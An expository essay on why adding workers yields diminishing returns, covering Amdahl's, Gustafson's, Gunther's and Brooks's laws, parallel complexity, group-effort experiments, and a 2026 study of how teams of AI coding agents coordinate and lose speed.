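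Brent proved a much more general result, that p processors can evaluate any formula with n terms that uses addition, multiplication and division in at most 4 log₂ n + 10(n − 1)/p steps, however deeply nested it is. This includes formulas such as a + x(b + x(c + …)), which seem to require working outwards from the innermost bracket. With a million terms and unlimited processors, the bound is about 80 steps. But rearranging the formula creates extra work, and with ten processors or fewer the bound does not guarantee any gain over one processor that works through the formula in order.

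Both methods need a short description of what each part would do with any input it might receive. A block of columns has only two possible inputs, a carry or no carry. But a negotiator can't prepare the second day of talks for every way the first might end, so the second day can't start until the first is over.

Trees also help much less if the partial results grow as people merge them. Suppose clerks sort a million cards by merging sorted piles in pairs, with one clerk doing each merge. They can pair the piles in any way, but the last merge still goes through all million cards. All the rounds take about two million steps, compared with about 20 million for a clerk working alone. The speedup is therefore at most about ten, however many clerks there are.

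Combining pieces of writing is often more like sorting cards than adding numbers, because an editor who joins two halves of a long report has to read both. Reading short summaries instead would save time, but the editor could miss a contradiction between a figure on page 12 and one on page 300 if the summaries leave either figure out.

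## Steps that must wait for earlier steps

A polling firm wants to interview 950 people about a proposed law. One employee could write the questionnaire in five days and then do ten interviews a day for 95 days. A hundred employees could finish the interviews in less than a day, but they can't start until the questionnaire is written. If a second writer wouldn't speed up the writing, no team can finish the survey in under five days.

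Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, used this argument against building computers out of many processors. About 40 percent of the instructions in programs of the time managed data, and this "housekeeping" appeared to be sequential. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share to 20 percent, but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, about 13 percent. Those shares would limit the speedup to 5 and 7.5 times, and Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times the speed of one processor.

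### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's paper has no equations, but the formula that people now call Amdahl's law takes only a few lines. Let the serial fraction, s, be the share of the one-worker time that workers can't divide. They split the remaining share, 1 − s, equally, so that part takes 1/p as long:

T(p) = T(1) × (s + (1 − s)/p)

Dividing T(1) by this time gives the speedup:

S(p) = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/p)

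As p grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/s. For the survey, s is 5 percent, so the speedup can't exceed 20. If writing the questionnaire took 50 of the 100 days, the limit would be 2.

| Workers, p | Speedup if s = 5% | Speedup if s = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| 19 | 10.0 | 1.9 |
| 171 | 18.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 2.0 |

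A team reaches half its ceiling when the two parts of the job take equally long, which happens at p = (1 − s)/s. For the survey, that means 19 workers, who spend five days waiting for the questionnaire and five days interviewing. The half-ceiling point is also the "knee" that Eager and colleagues defined. With s = 50 percent, the formula gives p = 1, so a lone worker is already at half the ceiling. Reaching nine tenths of the ceiling takes nine times as many workers, or 171 for the survey and 9 when s = 50 percent.

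Near the ceiling, speeding up the serial step helps far more than adding workers. With 1,000 interviewers, the survey takes about 5.1 days. Another 1,000 would save 0.05 days, while writing the questionnaire twice as fast would save 2.5 days. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential speed rises by nearly as much. In 1967, a single faster processor also seemed a better use of hardware than two processors. By a rule of thumb called Grosch's law, putting twice as much hardware into one computer made it four times as fast. Amdahl estimated that two processors with a shared memory would need 2.2 times the hardware and run only 1.8 times as fast.

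Under Amdahl's law, each extra worker reduces the time, but by less than the one before. The slope of T(p) is −T(1)(1 − s)/p², which is negative for every team size and approaches zero as the team grows. In the sum with a single collector, an extra worker can increase the time because the serial part grows with the team.

Confusing the two cases can produce very bad forecasts. Suppose a manager tests 100 workers on the million numbers and finds that the collector spends 99 steps on the subtotals, about 0.01 percent of the one-worker time. With that serial fraction, Amdahl's law gives a maximum speedup of 10,000, and a speedup of about 5,000 for a team of 10,000. The actual speedup for a team of 10,000 is 99, and no team does better than about 500. Measuring s on a handful of AI agents to predict what thousands could do carries the same risk.

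### Wide projects and deep ones

Amdahl's law divides steps into those that one worker must do alone and those that any number of workers can share. But in most projects, many tasks each need the results of a few others. You can draw such a project as a *dependency graph*, with a dot for each task and an arrow from each task to any task that needs its result. The work is then the total time for all the tasks, and the span is the total time for the tasks on the longest path along the arrows.

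Two hypothetical projects each consist of 100 one-day tasks. The wide project starts with one planning task, followed by 98 tasks that need only the plan and a final task that needs all 98 results. Its span, the time taken by the longest chain of dependent tasks, is three days. The deep project has 25 stages of four tasks, and each task after the first stage needs all four results from the stage before, so its span is 25 days.

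| Workers, p | Wide project, days | Speedup | Deep project, days | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 51 | 2.0 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 27 | 3.7 | 25 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 12 | 8.3 | 25 | 4.0 |
| 49 | 4 | 25.0 | 25 | 4.0 |
| 98 | 3 | 33.3 | 25 | 4.0 |

With four workers, the deep project finishes first because everyone is busy every day. In the wide project, three of the four have nothing to do on the first and last days. A manager who had only run the two projects with small teams would have no reason to expect that 98 people would finish the wide project eight times as fast as the deep one.

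The deep project has no obvious serial fraction s. There is never a day when only one person can work, which suggests s = 0, but that would mean the speedup has no ceiling. Setting s to span divided by work, or 25 percent, gives the correct ceiling of 4, but Amdahl's law then predicts a speedup of only 2.3 for four workers, who actually achieve 4. With this s, Amdahl's law is the same formula as Brent's bound in the previous section, so it gives a guaranteed minimum speedup.

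### Chains with no known shortcut

At the extreme, every task in a project needs the result of the one before. Repeated squaring is a standard example. Each step squares the current number and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 3,233. Starting from 5, the results are 25, 625, 2,665, 2,557 and so on. Workers can share one large multiplication, but they can't begin the next squaring until they have the previous result.

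This small example has a shortcut. Since 3,233 is 53 × 61, the remainders of the powers of 5 repeat after 52 × 60 = 3,120 multiplications. Anyone who knows this can find the result of a million squarings with a few dozen multiplications. But if the divisor is hundreds of digits long and is the product of two secret primes, nobody has published a way to skip ahead without first finding the primes.

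Another example is a chain of hashes. A hash function scrambles any input into a number of fixed length, and the chain feeds each output back in as the next input. Using a tree would again require a short description of what several rounds together do to any input, just as "multiply by 1,024" describes ten doublings. Nobody knows of such a description for two rounds of a good hash function.

Checking a chain is much easier to divide than computing it. Suppose one computer works through a million hashes and publishes every thousandth result. A thousand checkers can then each redo a different stretch of 1,000 hashes at the same time and confirm the whole chain in a thousandth of the time it took to compute.

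*Quantum precomputation* (2025) points out that some cryptographic tools depend on functions that do not parallelise. But failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that none exists, and proving it has turned out to be extremely hard for ordinary computations.

### What computer scientists have proved about such problems

In complexity theory, a problem is in the class P if one processor can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. It is in the class NC if processors working in parallel can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n, and the number of processors grows no faster than a fixed power of n. For a million items, log₂ n is about 20 and its square is about 400. Adding up a list of n numbers is in NC because n/2 processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in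 pairs, and so on, finishing in about log₂ n steps.

*Parallel dynamics and computational complexity of the Bak-Sneppen model* describes the classes NC and P using circuits of simple logic gates. Circuits for NC may be very wide but must be shallow, while circuits for P may be both wide and deep.

P-complete problems are the problems in P that are hardest to parallelise. The usual example is the circuit value problem, which is to work out the output of a logic circuit from its inputs. It is P-complete because any problem in P can be translated into such a circuit, so a fast parallel method for evaluating any circuit would solve every problem in P quickly. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo catalogued many other P-complete problems in *Limits to Parallel Computation* (1995).

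*The Complexity of the Comparator Circuit Value Problem* (2012) mentions several P-complete problems that come from "greedy" procedures, which make one choice at a time and never go back. Suppose a host goes through a list of acquaintances in alphabetical order and invites everyone who hasn't quarrelled with someone already invited. Whether the last person gets an invitation can depend on a long chain of earlier decisions, and finding this exact guest list is P-complete. But Karp and Wigderson showed in the 1980s that the problem is in NC if the host will accept any group of people on good terms to which nobody else could be added. Greenlaw and colleagues likewise suggest that an employee who finds that a design problem is P-complete should ask the boss to relax the requirements.

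Every problem in NC is also in P, since one processor can do the work of many in turn. If any P-complete problem is in NC, the two classes are the same, and every problem in P has a fast parallel solution. No one has proved that the classes differ. *Complexity, parallel computation and statistical physics* calls it a general assumption that they do, and practical conclusions often rest on it. For instance, *On the Parallelizability of Approval-Based Committee Rules* (2025) relies on a version of this assumption to show that some ways of electing a committee are inherently sequential to compute.

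Some problems in P are conjectured to need a circuit depth greater than any fixed power of log n. According to *Quantum precomputation*, the question dates from 1981 and was still open in October 2025. The best proven lower bound for problems in P was much weaker, at just under 3 log₂ n, or about 60 layers for a million inputs. It hadn't improved in over 30 years.

AI has since settled several old questions in the field. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists a proof that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. That proof doesn't decide whether NC equals P. As far as anyone knows, settling the more famous question of whether P equals NP wouldn't decide it either. That question was still open in early December 2026, according to Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity.

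Problems can also turn out to be more parallel than anyone had shown. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that five researchers had announced a fast parallel method for bipartite matching in June 2026. The task is to pair off n men and n women so that everyone gets a willing partner, or to show that this is impossible. Parallel methods from the 1980s relied on random choices and had a small chance of failing, but the new one needs no randomness. The result isn't evidence against the conjecture, since nobody had shown that matching was P-complete.

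These classes are only a rough guide for a manager. A project with 1,000 stages of 1,000 independent tasks each can keep 1,000 people busy and finish 1,000 times as fast as one person would. But if larger projects of the same kind have proportionally more stages and more tasks per stage, the number of steps grows with the square root of the work, which is too fast for NC. Conversely, a method that puts a problem in NC may need more processors than anyone could build.

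### Gustafson's reply

*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported results from Sandia National Laboratories that seemed to contradict Amdahl's law. Three physics programs with serial fractions of 0.4 to 0.8 percent had speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on 1,024 processors. The law gives only about 110 to 200 for those fractions.

The difference is that Sandia's researchers gave the larger machine a larger job. Gustafson argued that people who get more processors usually use them to simulate something in finer detail, and are content to wait as long as before. The part of the job that processors could share grew almost exactly 1,024-fold, while serial parts, such as loading the program, hardly grew.

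Let s′ be the serial share of the time measured on the parallel run, and let that run take one unit of time. A single worker would need the same s′ for the serial part and p times as long for the rest, so

Scaled speedup = s′ + (1 − s′)p

With 1,024 processors, the scaled speedup is 1,020 if s′ is 0.4 percent and 1,016 if s′ is 0.8 percent, close to Sandia's results. Gustafson's diagram labels the one-processor run "hypothetical". The scaled speedup therefore shows how busy the processors were on the large job, not how much time was saved on a job that would otherwise have been run on one processor.

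The survey shows how the two laws are compatible. With 100 interviewers, the firm can finish the original 950 interviews sooner, or it can still take 100 days and interview 95,000 people.

| | Same survey, sooner | Larger survey, same time |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 950 | 95,000 |
| Time for 100 workers | 5.95 days | 100 days |
| Time for one worker | 100 days | 9,505 days |
| Speedup | 16.8 | 95.05 |
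| Serial share of one worker's time, s | 5% | 0.05% |
| Serial share of the team's time, s′ | 84% | 5% |

Each formula gives the correct speedup in both columns if you use its own serial share. You can convert one share into the other with s = s′/(s′ + (1 − s′)p). Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, concluded that the laws are identical and that the dispute came from misunderstanding them. They seem to conflict only if you put 5 percent into both, which compares two surveys of different sizes.

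Amdahl's law is suited to a fixed job with a deadline. 100 interviewers can just about finish the survey if parliament votes in six days, but no number of interviewers can finish it if the vote is in four. Gustafson's law suits open-ended work, such as that of a statistics office with a fixed reporting period and a growing staff. People with deadlines need to know how long the same job would take with different numbers of workers, so Gustafson went too far in writing that hardly anyone outside academic research runs a job of fixed size on different numbers of processors. A research programme can often find more questions for extra staff to work on, but any single line of enquiry, including in AI research, may still have to wait for one experiment to finish before starting the next.

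A job's value may grow more slowly than its size. With random samples, 100 times as many interviews reduce a survey's margin of error only tenfold, from about 3 percentage points to 0.3. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) similarly notes that the work in scientific programs often grows faster than the size of the problem. In a three-dimensional simulation, halving the distance between grid points requires eight times as many points and often twice as many time steps. When it requires both, 1,024 times as much work makes the grid only about 5.7 times finer.

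### Lowering the serial fraction

The serial fraction depends on how a job is done, so a different method may lower it. If the polling firm adapts an old questionnaire in one day, the job takes one worker 96 days instead of 100, and the ceiling on speedup rises from 20 to 96. Amdahl allowed for some improvement of this kind when he estimated that designers might halve the housekeeping. He also acknowledged that engineers had overcome earlier bottlenecks in sequential computers, although it was hard to foresee how they would overcome the next ones.

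Sorting shows how much a redesign can achieve. The clerks who merged sorted piles of cards in the previous section could achieve a speedup of at most about ten. Greenlaw and colleagues find that, with this method, using more than about log n processors to sort n cards hardly helps. For a million cards, that is about 20 processors.

Greenlaw and colleagues then describe a method that replaces merging with comparisons of every pair of cards at once, using n² processors, one for each pair. Processors then add the results pairwise in trees to count how many cards each card outranks, which gives its place in the sorted pile. A million cards would take about 22 steps, compared with about two million for the merging clerks. This would need a trillion processors and roughly 100,000 times as much work as a lone clerk would do, though they add that better parallel methods exist.

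## Coordination costs that rise with team size

Programmers who write different parts of one program have to agree on some decisions, unlike workers who add up numbers or compare cards. If one programmer starts storing dates in a new format, everyone whose part reads those dates has to know. As the team grows, people spend more time keeping each other informed, and this can exceed the time that the extra people save.

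### Counting the channels

If everyone on a team of p workers talks to everyone else, the team has p(p − 1)/2 communication channels. Each worker talks to p − 1 others, and the total is halved because each channel connects two workers. A team of 3 has 3 channels, a team of 6 has 15, and a team of 12 has 66.

If everyone talks only to one coordinator, there are p − 1 channels. A hierarchy has the same number, because everyone except the head has one boss. The table assumes each boss has ten direct reports.

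| People | Channels if everyone talks to everyone | Channels with a coordinator or a hierarchy | Coordinator's own channels | Busiest person's channels in the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 55 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 111 | 6,105 | 110 | 110 | 11 |
| 1,111 | 616,605 | 1,110 | 1,110 | 11 |

The hierarchy keeps anyone from being overloaded, but messages take longer routes. In an organization of 1,111 people, a question from one branch to another may pass through five other people, any of whom may garble it.

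Counting channels overstates the delay, because different pairs can talk at the same time. Suppose every conversation takes an hour. If all 1,111 people must talk to each other, each spends 1,110 hours talking. A single coordinator also needs 1,110 hours, but the others can work in the meantime. In the hierarchy, all the bosses on one level can talk to their teams at once, so everyone's news can reach the head in 30 hours.

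Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, make a similar comparison for teams of AI agents. They caution that the formula counts possible channels, not the messages agents actually send. For example, two programmers whose parts of a program never interact may have nothing to discuss.

### Gunther's universal scalability law

In 1993 Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, proposed a formula that covers both waiting in line and staying consistent:

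S(p) = p / (1 + a(p − 1) + bp(p − 1))

Here a measures the delay from queueing for things workers share, such as a single printer, and b measures the delay from keeping each pair of workers consistent. If both are zero, the speedup is p. If only b is zero, the formula is Amdahl's law with a as the serial fraction. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (Holtman and Gunther, 2008) gives examples of each kind of job. Searching many texts at once involves neither delay, and tasks that need a lock involve queueing. An online reservation system involves both, since two clerks must not sell the same seat.

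It is easier to find the best team size from the time than from the speedup. Dividing T(1) by S(p) gives

T(p) = T(1) × ((1 − a)/p + a + b(p − 1))

The last term grows with p and not with p², because the pairs do their talking at the same time. The slope is T(1) × (−(1 − a)/p² + b), which is zero when

p* = √((1 − a)/b)

With a = 0.02 and b = 0.0005, p* is the square root of 1,960, or about 44 workers, and the speedup with that many workers is about 16. The table compares this with Amdahl's law, which leaves out the time workers spend keeping their work consistent.

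| Workers, p | Speedup with b = 0 | Speedup with b = 0.0005 | Efficiency with b = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 14.5 | 12.7 | 0.64 |
| 44 | 23.7 | 15.7 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 33.6 | 12.6 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 40.2 | 8.0 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 47.7 | 1.9 | 0.002 |

A team of 1,960 would be no faster than one person. Halving b raises the best speedup to 19.6 and moves the peak to about 63 workers. Halving a raises the best speedup to 18.5 but leaves the peak at about 44 workers.

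In *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, Gunther (2008) derived the universal scalability law from a model of a repair shop. Suppose p machines share one repairer and all break down at once, and none restarts until the repairer has fixed them all. The speedup then follows Amdahl's law. If each repair also takes longer the more machines are waiting, the speedup follows the universal law. Machines that break down at different times spend less time in the queue, so a team can exceed Amdahl's limit by staggering its requests.

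### How well the law fits real computers

According to Gunther, engineers commonly see programs slow down beyond some number of processors when many tasks write to the same data. Amdahl's law can't describe this slowdown, but the universal law can. *A Methodology for Optimizing Multithreaded System Scalability on Multi-cores* (2011) emphasises that the universal law needs only two adjustable numbers to cover both levelling off and slowing down.

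The measurements by Dutton and colleagues, described earlier, partly test the universal law. If a is zero, the law becomes the formula they fitted to five programs, with c equal to b × T(1). Only the sorting program slowed down within the range they tested, so it is the only one that provides evidence of a peak.

These measurements also show that a curve can fit well without revealing the cause of the delay. Dutton and colleagues assumed that one processor in charge of the others caused it, whereas Gunther's b stands for exchanges between pairs. Both explanations give the same curve but call for different remedies. An assistant for the processor in charge would help if that processor caused the delay, but would do little if exchanges between pairs did.

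Predicting the peak from small teams is also difficult. In the table above, leaving out the law's consistency term changes the speedup of ten workers by only 4 percent, which ordinary variation between runs could hide. At 100 workers, leaving it out almost triples the predicted speedup. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) notes that researchers other than Gunther had largely ignored systems beyond their peak, where the law differs most from its rivals. Using the law to forecast a slowdown is therefore risky, although it is a reasonable way to summarise measurements that already include one.

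### Waiting for the slowest worker

A team can lose time even if its members never communicate. When a job needs every piece, it takes as long as the slowest piece, and a larger team is more likely to include someone very slow.

Suppose a job needs 1,000 hours of work and the workers divide it equally. Each has a 1 percent chance of taking ten times as long as planned, perhaps because of a faulty computer. The chance that nobody is slow is 0.99ᵖ, so the expected time in hours is

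(1,000/p) × (1 + 9 × (1 − 0.99ᵖ))

| Workers, p | Chance that someone is slow | Planned hours | Expected hours | Expected hours if others redo late pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 100 | 186 | 110 |
| 100 | 63% | 10 | 67 | 17 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 1 | 10 | 2.8 |

Going from 10 workers to 100 cuts the planned time tenfold, but the expected time falls by less than a factor of three. In this example, slow workers reduce the gain from a larger team but don't reverse it.

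The last column shows the effect of duplicating late pieces. When the planned time is up, the manager gives a copy of each unfinished piece to a worker who has finished, and uses whichever result arrives first. With 100 workers, one piece is late on average, so duplication adds only about 1 percent to the work. The job then takes more than 20 hours only if two slow workers get the same piece, which has about a 1 percent chance of happening.

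Duplication works here because the delay comes from the worker. If a piece is late because it is harder than the others, a second worker will probably take just as long, so it would be better to divide the piece further.

### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an IBM operating system that more than 1,000 people worked on at its peak. Brooks (1975) argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that multiplying people by months measures what a project costs but not its progress. The book's best-known claim is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later".

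Brooks gave two main causes. Newcomers need training, which takes experienced colleagues' time and grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. People also have to communicate, and if every part of the program must fit with every other part, this effort grows as p(p − 1)/2 for p people. Dividing the job again also loses some finished work, and the result takes longer to test.

Brooks gives the example of a project that should take three people four months, or 12 person-months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain, so the manager adds two people to try to finish on time. One of the original three spends the third month training them, while the other two complete two person-months of work. That leaves five trained people with seven person-months of work and one month to do it.

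If training and the trainer's lost work were the only added burdens, the larger team would finish after 4.4 months, sooner than the five months the original three would have needed. Brooks judged that the project would be just as late as if nobody had joined. For that to happen, redividing the work and extra testing would have to take another three person-months, but he gave no measurement of either.

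It matters that the project is already late because newcomers need time to make up for the work lost in training them. In the example, a month of training takes one person-month from their trainer, and the newcomers then contribute two person-months every month. If training is the only loss counted, they make up for it a month and a half after they arrive. A long project has plenty of time for that early on, but it can still grow too fast. The notes to Brooks's book cite an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, that about 30 percent a year is as fast as the staff of a large project can keep growing.

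*Brooks' Law Repealed?* (McConnell, 1999) argued that managers apply the law too widely. A project that seems three weeks from completion may be six months from it, which would give new people enough time to become useful. McConnell also doubted that three people could do so much in two months that newcomers would need a month to catch up. And when a project misses its revised deadline after adding staff, the deadline may have been unrealistic. McConnell accepted that every project reaches a point after which adding people is counterproductive, but thought this point comes later than Brooks suggested.

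Small teams need much less communication, but Brooks recognised that they can be too slow for large projects. OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years. Ten excellent programmers, each 49 times as productive as an average member of the OS/360 team, would still have needed about ten years. Brooks therefore favoured Harlan Mills's proposal to organise programmers like a surgical team, in which one person designs and writes the program and the others support that person. A large project would have many such teams, but far fewer people would have to agree on the design because each team would have only one designer.

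### Tests on software projects

Abdel-Hamid and Madnick (1988), in *On the Portability of Quantitative Software Estimation Models*, simulated software projects using a model based on 27 interviews with managers and on published findings. When they replaced full-time staff with twice as many people working half-time on the project, total effort rose by 22 percent, from 3,795 working days to 4,641. About 90 percent of the increase came from communication and the rest from training. These results depend on the communication and training costs they assumed in the model.

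Data from actual projects give the law only limited support. QSM, a company that sells software for estimating projects, found that projects with large teams did not take notably longer than average. Small projects finished somewhat faster with large teams, but this advantage disappeared at about 100,000 lines of code. In larger projects, team size affected cost and quality more than speed. This comparison can't show whether adding people late causes delay, because managers may add people to projects already in trouble.

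Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, studied 201 open-source projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and edit code. The projects had more than 100,000 developers in total, in teams of two to 1,711 people. The researchers counted everyone who had contributed code within a 42-week period as a team member, and measured how much code the team had changed in several ways.

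In one study, doubling the team was associated with 22 to 30 percent less output per member, after controlling for how many colleagues' code each member edited and what share of their edits were to other people's code. Returns therefore diminished, but the larger team would still produce about 40 to 56 percent more in total.

*Oops!... I did it again* (Gote et al., 2025) concluded that Brooks's law applies to collaborative software development, but it tested the effect of team size, not of adding people to late projects. It also measured changes to code instead of the time a team took to finish a planned product. In open-source projects, many people contribute only occasionally, which lowers output per member even if they take up none of the others' time.

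Other researchers have found the opposite. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argues that the output of open-source teams grows faster than their size. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) reports the same effect in GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors, but finds that it weakens above ten members. Gote and colleagues attribute such conflicting results to differences in which projects researchers choose and how they measure productivity. They excluded personal projects, copies and inactive projects, and deliberately sampled teams of all sizes, so their estimate is probably the better guide to large teams. But very small teams may still gain from an extra member.

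### Pulling ropes and shouting

Unlike records of real projects, experiments can control who joins a group. Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, collected data in the 1880s on how well people push and pull loads. Kravitz and Martin (1986), in *Ringelmann rediscovered*, tracked down the original article and found that comparing groups with individuals was a secondary aim of his.

Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979) report in *Many Hands Make Light the Work* that in Ringelmann's experiment, one person pulled with an average force of 63 kilograms, three people with 160 and eight with 248. Each member of the group of eight therefore contributed 49 percent as much as a person pulling alone. Ringelmann mainly blamed poor coordination, such as people pulling at slightly different moments, but also knew that motivation could matter.

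Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, tried to separate losses caused by poor coordination from those caused by reduced effort. They first had 102 male students pull a rope attached to a gauge, alone and in groups of two to six, with footrests to stop them from slipping. Output per person fell to 82 percent of the solo level in groups of three but only a little further in groups of six. The researchers then tested 36 other students who wore blindfolds and believed that up to five people were pulling behind them. Those people only pretended to pull, so any loss had to come from reduced effort.

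Latane and colleagues ran a similar experiment with shouting. Six groups of six men wore blindfolds and headphones that played loud noise, so nobody could tell who else was shouting. Sometimes a man shouted alone but thought others were shouting with him. The table shows output per person in both experiments, as a percentage of what a person produced when he knew he was alone.

| Task | Group size | In real groups | When others only seemed to take part |
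|---|---|---|---|
| Rope pulling | 2 | 91% | 90% |
| Rope pulling | 3 | 82% | 85% |
| Rope pulling | 6 | 78% | 86% |
| Shouting | 2 | 66% | 82% |
| Shouting | 6 | 36% | 74% |

Reduced effort accounts for most of the loss in rope pulling. In groups of six, output fell by 22 percentage points, and 14 of those points were lost even when nobody else was pulling. For shouting, Latane and colleagues concluded that effort and coordination each caused about half of the loss. In groups of six, however, effort accounts for only 26 of the 64 points. The rest includes a physical loss, because sound waves can partly cancel each other out.

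The exact shares are uncertain. The two rope experiments used different students, and Latane and colleagues pointed out that students who thought they were pulling alone also thought more people were watching, which may have made them pull harder. The shouting experiment kept the audience the same size and still found a loss of effort. Groups of every size tested produced more in total than one person did, and none of the experiments found a point at which an extra person reduced the total.

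### A larger team with a harder task

In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) studied a task that, unlike rope pulling, involves planning and lets team members correct each other's mistakes. They randomly assigned 258 online workers to 47 teams of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 people. Each team had an hour to go through 1,567 social-media messages about a typhoon in the Philippines and map the damage they described. Team members could see each other's reports and talk in chat rooms, but had no instructions on how to organise themselves.

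The researchers compared each map with a checked list of 49 events. Each team's score combined the share of its reports that were correct with the share of the 49 events it found. Larger teams scored higher, although many of their members complained that there were too many people to coordinate. Each person in the largest teams put in about 30 percent less effort than someone working alone, and spent a larger share of that effort on easy tasks such as discarding irrelevant messages. Effort fell even though pay depended on each person's active time as well as on the team's performance.

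To find out whether working together was worth this loss of effort, Mao and colleagues pooled the reports of people who had worked alone. Small pooled groups generally did better than real teams with the same amount of working time. But real teams of 16 or more scored an average of 0.535 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.348 for pooled groups of similar size. The pooled groups found more of the events but also made more false reports. Members of real teams could correct false reports and avoid reporting the same event twice.

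Coordination therefore improved the result more than the lost effort reduced it, at least in large teams. Nobody checked the pooled reports, and an editor who did so might have closed some of the gap. The experiment had only four teams of each size (8, 16 and 32 people), and it measured map quality after an hour, not the time needed to finish. It does not show that 64 people would do better than 32.

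### Which costs would carry over to copies of an AI model

Copies of an AI model don't get tired and have no obvious reason to put in less effort when others are working, so the loss of effort in the human experiments is a poor guide to how they would perform. But they can still interfere with each other. *Scaling of speed with group size in cooperative transport*, a study of ants, cites experiments in which larger groups of cleaning robots got in each other's way more and cleaned less per robot.

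Training newcomers should also take less time with AI agents. A new copy of an agent has the same general skills as the others, and many copies can read a project's documents at the same time without an experienced colleague to teach them. A developer could also start new copies from an agent's saved working record, so they begin with what it has learned about the project. The copies would still lose time if the record left out important decisions, and dividing the work again could waste finished work.

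The need to communicate carries over more fully. Two copies of a model may start with the same information, but once they work on different parts, neither has what the other has found or changed. Identical copies may make similar guesses about how the parts should fit together, which could save some messages, but they may also make the same mistake. Each copy still has to read and use the messages it receives, even if sending them takes almost no time. Slow pieces also remain a problem. Duplicating a late piece would help if a computer had failed, but would help less if the piece was difficult for the model.

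Suppose AI agents could cut the time needed to keep each pair consistent to a hundredth of that in the earlier example, with a still at 0.02. The best team size would grow from 44 to about 443, and the speedup would rise from about 16 to 41. Even if keeping pairs consistent took no time, the speedup could not exceed 50, because the agents would still have to queue for whatever they share, such as a test machine or a human reviewer.

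## AI agents dividing a task among themselves

Researchers have begun to study AI agents that share a task, but they measure different things. These include whether a team finishes sooner than one agent, succeeds more often, or uses fewer tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write and that AI companies charge for. A team can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Twenty small pieces of code

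In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) timed teams of one to five agents on programming jobs. All the agents in a team used the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each job consisted of 20 short functions (pieces of a program) for a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data or a drawing tool. Each function went in its own file and came with tests that the agents could run.

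Some functions used others, so an agent had to wait until the team had finished the functions its own relied on. Every job had a parallel version with 18 independent functions and a chain of two dependent ones, a mixed version with a chain of ten, and a serial version with a chain of 16. In the first experiment, a program assigned the functions in advance and gave each chain to a single agent.

| Version | Functions in the chain | Speedup for five agents by Amdahl's law | Speedup for five agents with a perfect schedule |
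|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Mixed | 10 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Serial | 16 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Mieczkowski and colleagues used Amdahl's law as an upper limit on speedup, with the chain's share of the functions as the serial fraction. But the law assumes that no other work is done during the serial part, and here the other agents can write the independent functions while one agent works through the chain. If every function takes equally long and coordination takes no time, five agents can exceed this limit in all three versions, as four workers did in the deep project described earlier. A team whose speedup is below the limit is therefore losing time to something other than the chain.

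Teams gained most on parallel jobs, less on mixed ones and almost nothing on serial ones, as the law predicts. But even on parallel jobs, the typical speedup was only 2.19, significantly below the law's predictions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't fall clearly below the predictions.

The way the program assigned the work probably explains part of the loss. In one mixed job, a Gemini agent with nothing left to do kept offering to take over another agent's functions, and congratulated that agent on finishing each one. At least two of those functions didn't depend on the chain, so the idle agent could have written them. In that run, 45 percent of the replies contributed nothing to the job.

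### When agents choose their own work

In the second experiment, the agents decided among themselves who would write what. The median speedup across all runs was 0.88, so a typical team took about 14 percent longer than one agent. With assigned work, the median speedup was 1.36. The median number of failed tests during a run was 19, compared with 4 for assigned work.

Agents overwrote some of each other's work, either by editing the same file in the same round or by replacing a file that another agent had written earlier. They also tried to write functions that depended on others not yet written. In one team of three, every agent claimed the first function at once, and one planned to round numbers to two decimal places while another planned to round to three. A lock blocked edits to a file another agent was holding, but it couldn't resolve differences in design.

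Teams that chose their own work also sent more messages, and the number of messages grew with team size. They had more idle rounds, in which an agent sent messages but completed nothing. One agent reported 13 times in a row that it was still blocked.

The one advantage of free choice was that a slow agent held up the others less, because faster agents could pick up unfinished functions. In a typical round, the slowest agent took 2.64 seconds longer than average when work was assigned and 1.42 seconds longer when agents chose. This saving was too small to make up for the conflicts.

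Token use often rose faster than speed. On serial jobs, teams with assigned work used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent, for a speedup of 1.13. When agents chose their own work, larger teams used more tokens but weren't any faster.

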